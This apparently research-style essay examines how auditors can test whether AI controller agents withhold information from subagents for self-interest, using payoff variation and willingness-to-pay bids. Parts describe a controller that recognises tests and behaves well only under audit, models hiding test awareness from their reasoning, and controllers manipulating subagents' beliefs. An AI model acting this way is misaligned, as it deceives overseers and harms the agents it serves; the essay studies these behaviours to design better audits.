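The auditor should test more than the reasons that the controller gives, and should vary the controller's stake even if the controller never mentions it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analyse a model that reports which parts of its input influenced its answer, and an auditor who can check only some of them. If the auditor mostly checks the factors that the model calls important, the model can avoid scrutiny by reporting fewer of them. Reserving some checks for factors chosen without regard to the report removes this advantage.

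### A controller that recognises the audit

A controller with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when someone is testing it, might pass the audit without caring about the group. Suppose it has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, but believes that evaluators will reward it with 3 units for each unit of group welfare it protects. At *P* = +2 and *W* = −2, its expected gain from withholding is 2 − 3 × 2 = −4, so it withholds in only 2 percent of the audit's runs, as a controller with *b* = 3 would. In deployment, where it expects no such reward, it withholds in 88 percent of runs. Even if it recognised only nine tests in ten, it would withhold in about 10 percent of the audit's runs, and the auditor might dismiss these as lapses.

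Hiding the controller's choice from the restricted agents doesn't rule out self-interest, because the controller still expects the evaluators to see it. Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it realises its actions have no real consequences.

Perrault and Wilder looked for explicit references to a test, simulation or artificial scenario in 400 responses from each model. GLM made such references in 19 percent of baseline responses, 27 percent of public responses and 46 percent of responses when an evaluation was announced. The figures for Fable were 4, 5 and 29 percent. Sol made them in 4 of its 400 responses. The models often did not mention even an explicit announcement, so these rates are a minimum for how often they recognised a test.

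A falling rate can therefore be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether it had been a test, the model identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

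Reading a model's internal activity does not yet solve the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Three families of methods that look for awareness in a model's internal activity all failed to reliably predict when the symbol would appear. The effect of awareness on behaviour is also uncertain. Donnelly and colleagues cite some studies in which changing a model's awareness altered its behaviour, and others in which adding or removing explicit statements of awareness made little difference. Karvonen and colleagues point out that no clean prompt edit can settle whether unspoken awareness caused a behaviour. An auditor cannot remove a model's suspicion and leave everything else unchanged, as they can when moving a show down a list.

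### What realistic settings can fix

Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that their environment is plainly artificial, and an audit that states *P* and *W* in neat numbers would be too. This artificiality is becoming harder to disguise. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to tell recorded tests from real use. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score. In each of the three commercial families they tested, the newest model scored highest.

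Realistic settings can remove many of the clues that a model is being tested. An OpenAI method takes recent real conversations, removes the assistant's reply and has the model under test write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a comparison using GPT-5.2 in which a detector, when asked directly, classified at least 98.9 percent of recordings from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, or at most about 14 percent. Realistic results for a model's tool use are still difficult to simulate.

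An auditor could do the same with an orchestrator by replaying recorded histories, as described earlier, but from real jobs instead of a game.

The payoffs are harder to disguise. Few deployed controllers are told what they will gain by keeping a subagent uninformed, so adding such a statement to a real record could reveal the test. Where possible, the auditor should use an incentive already present in the job. For example, an orchestrator that writes one section of a report itself might learn that the client will grade each section separately. Withholding a useful source from the subagents would then make its own section look better by comparison.

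*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it examines arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't use models for yet. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test, however lifelike the files and messages are. A controller offered a large reward to keep vital information from other agents might reason the same way.

The auditor can estimate how much this matters by building scenarios that range from obviously artificial to nearly indistinguishable from real use. Separate runs of the same model can rate how much each scenario resembles a test, but these ratings don't show whether the controller recognised the test when it made its decision. The auditor then measures *b* at each level of realism. If the controller's apparent concern for the group shrinks as the scenarios become more realistic, it was probably acting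 for the evaluators. If *b* stays the same, this is less likely, though the controller may still have recognised even the most realistic scenarios as tests.

When the stakes are small, the auditor could randomly vary a real controller's reward during ordinary work instead of running a simulation. The controller would have no artificial setting to detect. But any withholding would have real effects on the restricted agents, so this method suits only harms that the agents' users have agreed to risk. The most serious cases would still need a simulation.

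## What restricted agents would pay for the withheld information

The welfare test requires a figure for *W*, the group's gain from withholding. In a game with points, an auditor can measure *W* by restarting the agents with and without the information. Ordinary work often has no points, and the subagent may know better than the auditor what the information was worth. For example, a subagent that researches rents for a client may know better which missing document would have changed its findings. The auditor can then ask the subagent for its willingness to pay, which is the most it would give up to receive the information. The answer is evidence about how withholding affects the subagent, but the auditor still has to vary the controller's payoffs to learn why the controller withheld the information.

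### The value of information

The value of information to an agent is the payoff it can expect if it decides after receiving the information, minus the payoff it can expect if it decides without it. Suppose an agent may join a venture with a partner who is reliable with probability 0.6. Joining pays 10 if the partner is reliable and −10 if not, and staying out pays 0. An agent that knows only the probability does best to join, and expects

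0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it learns in advance what the partner is like, it joins only with a reliable one, and expects

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The information is therefore worth 4. A risk-neutral agent should pay up to that amount, since at a price of 4 it expects 6 − 4 = 2, the same as without the information.

All of this value comes from the 40 percent of cases in which the news changes the decision, since the agent would have joined a reliable partner anyway. Imperfect news is worth less, and sometimes nothing. For example, the agent may be able to get only a reference, which is right in a share *s* of cases. If it joins after a good reference and stays out after a bad one, it expects 10*s* − 4. A reference that is right 80 percent of the time gives it 4, so the reference is worth 2. One that is right 60 percent of the time gives it 2, the same as joining without a reference,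 so it is worth nothing. A good reference would raise the chance of a reliable partner to 69 percent and a bad one would lower it to 50, but neither would make staying out the better choice.

*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) proves a similar result for a language model that can find out about its reader before it writes. Learning about readers has no value if the same message is best for all of them, even if they differ widely in how likely they are to misread a message. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the calculation to decide when an agent should interrupt its user with a question. The agent compares the expected gain from the answer with the burden on the user. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and up to 1.36 utility points better when the burden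 was high.

### A procedure that rewards an honest bid

An agent has little reason to think hard about a hypothetical price. If the auditor charged whatever the agent offered, it would gain by offering less than the information was worth. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which its three namesakes published in 1964, avoids both problems:

1. The auditor describes the information and the range of possible prices.
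2. The agent states a bid.
3. The auditor draws a price at random from the range.
4. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the agent receives the information and pays the price drawn, not its bid. Otherwise it receives nothing and pays nothing.
5. The agent makes its decision.

The bid affects only which prices the agent accepts, so the best bid is the information's true value. Suppose the venture agent bids 6 for news worth 4. If the price turns out to be 5, it buys and loses 1. If it bids 3 and the price is 3.50, it misses a gain of 0.50. If it bids 4, it buys at every price below the news's value and at no price above it.

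*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) used the procedure to measure what participants would pay for AI-written text, and states that honest bidding is best whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. The participants had read the texts before they bid. The withheld information is a gamble for an agent that has not yet read it, and for gambles the result holds only if the agent maximises expected utility.

The penalty for a careless bid can be small. If every price from 0 to 10 is equally likely, a bid of 4 earns the venture agent 0.80 on average, a bid of 3 earns 0.75 and a bid of 6 earns 0.60. If prices ran only from 2 to 6, the agent would lose about 0.13 by bidding 3 instead of 4, up from 0.05. But the agent might take a narrow range as a hint about what the information is worth and change its bid.

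For language models, repeated offers at fixed prices may work better than a stated bid. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between travel options for a user and inferred their willingness to pay with a logit model. The auditor could do the same with information. If an agent buys in 73 percent of runs at a price of 2 and in 27 percent at a price of 6, the log-odds of buying are about +1 and −1, so its willingness to pay is halfway between the prices, at 4.

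Whichever method the auditor uses, the payment should not go to the controller. If it did, the controller would profit from withholding whatever the agents valued most, and the probe would change the behaviour it was meant to help explain.

### Why a high bid does not prove harm

An agent's bid does not account for how the disclosure would affect everyone else. In the example where agents A and B insure each other by agreeing to split 100 units, each has a utility of 7.07 when neither knows who is due the money. Suppose the controller tells only A, and B does not suspect it. If A is due the money, it refuses to sign and has a utility of 10, while B gets nothing. If B is due the money, A signs and each has 7.07. A's expected utility is therefore (10 + 7.07) / 2 = 8.54, and B's is (0 + 7.07) / 2 = 3.54.

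| Who learns the state | A's expected utility | B's expected utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| A, without B's knowledge | 8.54 | 3.54 | 12.07 |
| A, and B knows that A knows | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the third case, A would sign only if B were due the money. B could work out from A's willingness to sign that the money was due, and would refuse.

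A would pay well for secret news. Its highest bid is the price *c* at which it is no better off than without the news:

(√(100 − *c*) + √(50 − *c*)) / 2 = 7.07, or *c* = 21.9.

B would need 28.1 units in compensation to be as well off as before, which is more than A would pay. A controller that served the group would therefore keep the news from A, even though A would give up more than a fifth of the 100 units to get it.

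If B also heard the announcement, A would not pay for it and would instead have to receive 12.5 units to be as well off as before. If each agent also had the second job from the earlier version of the example, both would be willing to pay about 30 units for the same announcement. A price for the news therefore means little unless the auditor specifies who else will hear it and what the agents can do with it.

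The auditor should also ask the agents that a disclosure would affect indirectly, because A's bid doesn't reflect what B would lose if A learned the state. The auditor has to ask B in a separate run how much compensation it would need for that loss, since the question would warn B that A might know the state. For an announcement to everyone, the auditor can pick one agent at random in each run and use only that agent's bid to decide whether to make the announcement, so that no agent can bid low and rely on the others to pay.

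The range of prices has to extend below zero because some agents would rather not have the information. If agent A needs 12.5 units to accept an announcement, it should bid −12.5. If the price drawn is −20, A hears the announcement and receives 20 units. If the price is −5, A doesn't hear the announcement and receives nothing. The auditor should ask every agent how much it would pay or need to be paid to hear the announcement. If asked instead what it would pay to prevent the announcement, A would say 25 units, twice as much. A values money most when it would otherwise have nothing, so a smaller sum is enough to compensate it in that case.

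### Bids and group welfare together

The table combines the restricted agent's bid with the effect of disclosure on the group. Each cell lists the explanations for the controller's silence that are still possible.

| The restricted agent would | Disclosure would raise group welfare | Disclosure would lower group welfare |
|---|---|---|
| pay to receive the information | Silence harms the agent and the group. The controller may be manipulating them, misjudging the effects or following a fixed rule. | The agent wants an advantage over the others. The controller may be protecting them, or may profit from a silence that happens to help. |
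| pay nothing | The agent may not realise what it is missing, or the benefit may go to others. The low bid does not clear the controller. | The agent gives up nothing it values, and the others gain. The controller may be protecting the group or saving itself the effort of sending a message. |
| pay to avoid the information | The controller may favour this agent over the others, or may have overlooked their gain. | Silence helps the agent and the group. The controller may be serving them or itself. |

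The lower left cell might contain news of a fault that the restricted agent would have to pay to repair. That agent would rather not know about the fault, but the other agents need it repaired. A controller that withheld the news would please the agent it restricted and harm the others.

An auditor should begin with cases in the upper left cell, where manipulative restriction is possible and the harm is clearest. Suppose a controller knows whether the partner in a venture is reliable, and the developers give it 2 points each time the agent joins. If the controller stays silent, the agent always joins and the controller earns 2 points. If it shares what it knows, the agent joins 60 percent of the time and the controller earns 1.2 points on average. The controller's gain from withholding is therefore *P* = +0.8. The agent's bid gives the other payoff, *W* = −4, if the venture affects no other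 agent and the bid is in the same units as the controller's points.

The auditor can then reverse the commission, so the controller loses 2 points per venture. *P* becomes −0.8 and *W* stays at −4. Under the audit's choice model, a purely self-interested controller with *a* = 1 and *r* = 0 would withhold in 69 percent of runs with the original commission and 31 percent with the reversed one. A welfare-serving controller with *b* = 1 would withhold in 2 percent of runs under either commission. Without the bid or some other measure of *W*, the auditor could still detect the response to *P*, but could not tell how much harm the controller was willing to cause for its commission.

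### Selling something the buyer has not seen

Restricted agents often can't price the information because they don't know it exists. A bid also depends on what the agent already believes, and the controller may have chosen most of what the agent has read. The controller can therefore lower the bid without reducing the harm from withholding. If the venture agent thinks the partner is reliable with probability *p*, and *p* is at least 0.5, it expects the news to be worth 10 × (1 − *p*). At 0.6 it bids 4. If the controller has raised the agent's estimate to 0.95 by showing it only the partner's successes, the agent bids 0.50. The true probability is still 0.6, so the news would still raise the agent's average payoff from 2 to 6.

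A controller could also inflate the price. If the partner is in fact reliable 95 percent of the time, the news is worth 0.50, but an agent that the controller has misled into estimating 50 percent will bid 5. The auditor can check for both distortions by giving a fresh copy of the agent the same decision and a representative record instead of the controller's selection. A large gap between the two bids would indicate that the controller had shaped the agent's beliefs, but not that it had done so on purpose.

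The simplest way to offer information is to describe its category, such as "the partner's record on earlier ventures". The agent can then estimate how likely the record is to change its mind. The description must be the same whether the record is good or bad, because offering "a warning about your partner" would reveal most of the information before the agent bought it. Even a neutral description may alert an agent to a risk it had not considered. Its bid is then a better measure of the information's value, but no longer reflects what the agent would have asked for by itself.

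Alternatively, the auditor can offer a sealed message and say only that the controller decided not to send it. This reveals less, but the agent can bid only what it expects such messages to be worth on average. If one withheld message in ten is worth 4 and the others are worthless, it should bid 0.40 for each, including the valuable one. Sealed bids are better evidence of how much an agent thinks the controller keeps from it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that in a real market, sellers with valuable information leave when buyers will pay only the average price, which lowers the average further, until only worthless information remains. If sellers instead let buyers inspect the information, buyers no longer need to pay because they already have it and cannot forget it, a problem economists call Arrow's information paradox.

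If the auditor asks for a valuation after disclosing the information, the agent knows what it is valuing, but its answer no longer determines whether it gets anything. Even an honest answer will differ from the earlier bid. The venture agent should have bid 4 beforehand, but news that the partner is unreliable saves it 10, and news that the partner is reliable saves it nothing. Over many runs the average is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the auditor can recover the value as long as the sample is not limited to memorable warnings.

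A language model can inspect information before deciding whether to buy it and retain nothing if it declines, which a human buyer can't do. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated market in which language-model buyers inspect vendors' information this way. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends the method by letting the model that inspects an item consult the market again before it decides. An auditor could similarly show the withheld record to a temporary copy of the restricted agent and ask the copy how much the original should pay for it.

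The original must not find out what the copy decided. In the venture, only bad news is worth paying for, so if the original learned that the copy had refused to buy, it would know without paying that the partner was reliable. If the auditor wants only a valuation, it can end the run after the copy answers.

### What households would pay for a letter

Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, measured people's willingness to pay for a kind of information they had already received. An energy company in New York State mailed about 10,000 households letters that compared their gas use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. After receiving up to four letters over one winter, the households were asked in a survey how much four more would be worth to them the next winter.

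Allcott and Kessler used a list of seven choices instead of a single bid. One choice was between a $10 cheque and a $9 cheque with four more letters. A household that took the letters valued them at $1 or more. Other choices were between a $10 cheque with the letters and a smaller cheque without them, so a household could give up money to avoid the letters. The company drew one of the seven choices by lottery and sent each household the option it had picked, so households did best by answering honestly.

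The average household would pay about $2.80 for the letters. According to *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, one in five would pay at least $9, while 34 percent would not want the letters even for free. In an earlier version of their paper, Allcott and Kessler (2016) reported that 56 percent of this reluctant group valued the letters between zero and −$1, so many were close to indifferent. About a quarter of the households answered the survey, and the averages are adjusted for differences between those who answered and those who didn't.

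This reluctance hardly showed in the households' ordinary behaviour. Only 16 had cancelled the letters by the following September, although any of them could have. Likewise, an auditor should not assume that an agent is satisfied with what a controller sends or withholds just because it never complains. The agent may not be in the habit of complaining, or may have no obvious way to do it.

Many households also valued the letters for more than their help with decisions. In the phone survey, 39 percent of those asked thought that more letters would not help them save any gas. By the venture's definition, the letters should have been worth nothing to them, yet their valuations varied as widely as everyone else's. Allcott and Kessler attribute this to feelings such as pride and guilt. Households reminded of the comparison with neighbours were willing to pay $0.69 less, though the evidence for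 that difference is fairly weak (p ≈ 0.076).

J-PAL puts the net social gain from the whole programme at $0.77 per household, after subtracting about $2.10 for the money, time, discomfort and other costs that households bore to save energy. Leaving out these costs would make the gain look almost four times as large. An auditor could make the same mistake by counting only the improvement in a subagent's results after disclosure. Reading and checking a document takes time and space in the context window, and a well-judged bid allows for both.

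Allcott and Kessler treat willingness to pay as a measure of welfare only where people understand what they are buying, so they measured it in households that had already received a winter's letters. The auditor could similarly give restricted agents a trial period in which they receive everything the controller withholds, and then ask them to bid for the same service on later tasks. The agents would know what kind of information they were missing but not what the next message contained. Each agent would need to remember the trial or have a summary of it in its prompt.

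### People who restrict others with nothing to gain

Even a controller with no stake in a disclosure may restrict information for reasons other than the group's good. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) tested people in a comparable position. They asked 303 participants in Cologne, called choice architects, to decide which of three payment options a later participant, the chooser, could have. One menu offered €15 in six months and nothing today, €2 today and €9 in six months, or €4 today and €2 in six months. The architects' own pay did not depend on what they allowed. They could also leave an option available and advise against it.

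The architects removed the least patient option 32.7 percent of the time, the middle one 11.6 percent and the most patient one 5.1 percent. When they restricted the menu, they described the smaller menu as better for the chooser in 65 percent of cases and as worse in about a quarter. Architects with no stake in the choice therefore sometimes imposed restrictions that they themselves did not consider helpful.

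To put a price on the restrictions, Ambuehl and colleagues also had each architect make a series of choices between giving the chooser the full menu and giving the smaller menu with money added to or deducted from the chooser's pay. On average, architects who had removed an option valued the smaller menu at about 5 cents to the chooser. The relationship between restricting a menu and valuing the restriction was not statistically significant on this measure, which Ambuehl and colleagues attribute partly to the measure's complexity. The relationship was much clearer when they just asked which menu was better.

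The architects took some account of the choosers' wishes. On average, they allowed about €0.31 less early money to choosers who called themselves impatient and regretted it than to those who were content with their impatience. But they wrongly assumed that other people would choose much as they did. Patient architects imposed more patience, yet expected their limits to affect choosers about as often as impatient architects did. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the interventions were systematically misguided even by the architects' own aims.

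These architects withheld options, not information. The two are similar for someone who decides alone and reasons well, because neither an extra option nor free information can make that person worse off. Withholding either one to help a lone chooser therefore assumes that the chooser will make a mistake. The architects' behaviour suggests that an auditor should ask a controller with no stake to predict each restricted agent's bid, then compare the predictions with the actual bids. A controller that withholds information because it assumes every agent shares its priorities should make large errors, and may disclose more once it sees the bids.

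The controller may instead accept that an agent wants the information but believe that the agent is wrong to want it. A chooser who prefers €4 today would pay to get that option back, even though the architect who removed it thinks the chooser is better off without it. Bids measure how much the agents themselves value the information, so if the auditor uses them to calculate *W*, a controller that tries to protect agents from their own preferences will appear to harm them. The auditor has to decide beforehand whether to count this as harm.

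### Language models as buyers of information

A limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which language-model agents put a price on information a controller had withheld from them. The closest studies concern advice, questions and the right to speak. They give an idea of how far an auditor could trust agents' bids.

In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven open-weight models could answer a question alone or accept a score deduction to consult an expert. The experiment covered 54 combinations of the expert's accuracy, a fixed deduction for consulting and a deduction for waiting. All seven models sometimes sought help even when doing so guaranteed a lower score. In numerical tasks, the prompt gave the expert's accuracy and the deductions. The models could compare such numbers accurately, yet they chose the higher-scoring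 action in only 58.5 to 69.0 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for random choice.

People can also buy too little information. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), evaluators could buy signals about a candidate for about 5 cents each. They bought 2.3 on average, though someone who updated beliefs correctly would always have bought at least three. About half the time, evaluators stopped when another signal was worth more than 50 cents to them. An agent trained on human writing might therefore bid low out of the same reluctance, or bid high out of a trained habit of asking for help.

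An auditor can measure such a habit by also offering information certain to be useless, such as the record of a partner in a venture that has already closed. If an agent bids 3 for that record and 7 for a record that could change its decision, the difference of 4 is a better estimate of the second record's value than the bid of 7. Offering several records of known value would show whether the agent's bids rise in proportion to value.

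The auditor can also supply the probabilities. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that language-model agents can reason about the best balance between exploring and acting when the prompt gives them prior probabilities. If the auditor tells the agent that the partner has a 0.6 chance of being reliable, the agent does not have to guess the odds, so a failure to bid near 4 would suggest poor calculation or a habit. The auditor would then repeat the offer without the probability to measure how much the agent's own beliefs, including any that the controller had shaped, changed the bid.

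Bids depend on budgets as well. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), language-model agents bid in auctions for the chance to send messages. They stayed silent more often with a budget of 100,000 tokens for the whole task than with a million. Those agents were bidding to send information rather than receive it, but a small budget would limit buyers too. An agent with 10 credits cannot bid 22 for news, however much the news would help it. Restricted agents should therefore start with equal budgets large enough to cover any plausible bid.

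Even an agent that calculates perfectly may not care about the currency. Perrault and Wilder point out that it is unclear what models want, and that models may not respond to money as humans do. They suggest relying on a model's willingness to play a role in which credits matter, or training a model to value a fictitious currency. They consider it an open question which approach would better predict behaviour elsewhere. They also propose using tasks that a model prefers as rewards, and cite researchers who argue that models have such preferences. The auditor could ask how many preferred tasks a restricted agent would exchange for the withheld information. If the agent ranked several pieces of information in the same order whether it offered tasks or credits, the ranking would be less likely to come from the role it was playing.

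In deployed systems, a subagent could get the withheld information by using tokens it needs for its own work. For example, a subagent with 20,000 tokens left to finish its report could use 2,000 of them to read the document that the orchestrator withheld. The auditor can vary the document's length and record the length at which the subagent stops requesting it. Reading the document leaves fewer tokens for the report the subagent is already working on, and the offer looks like an ordinary choice about what to read.
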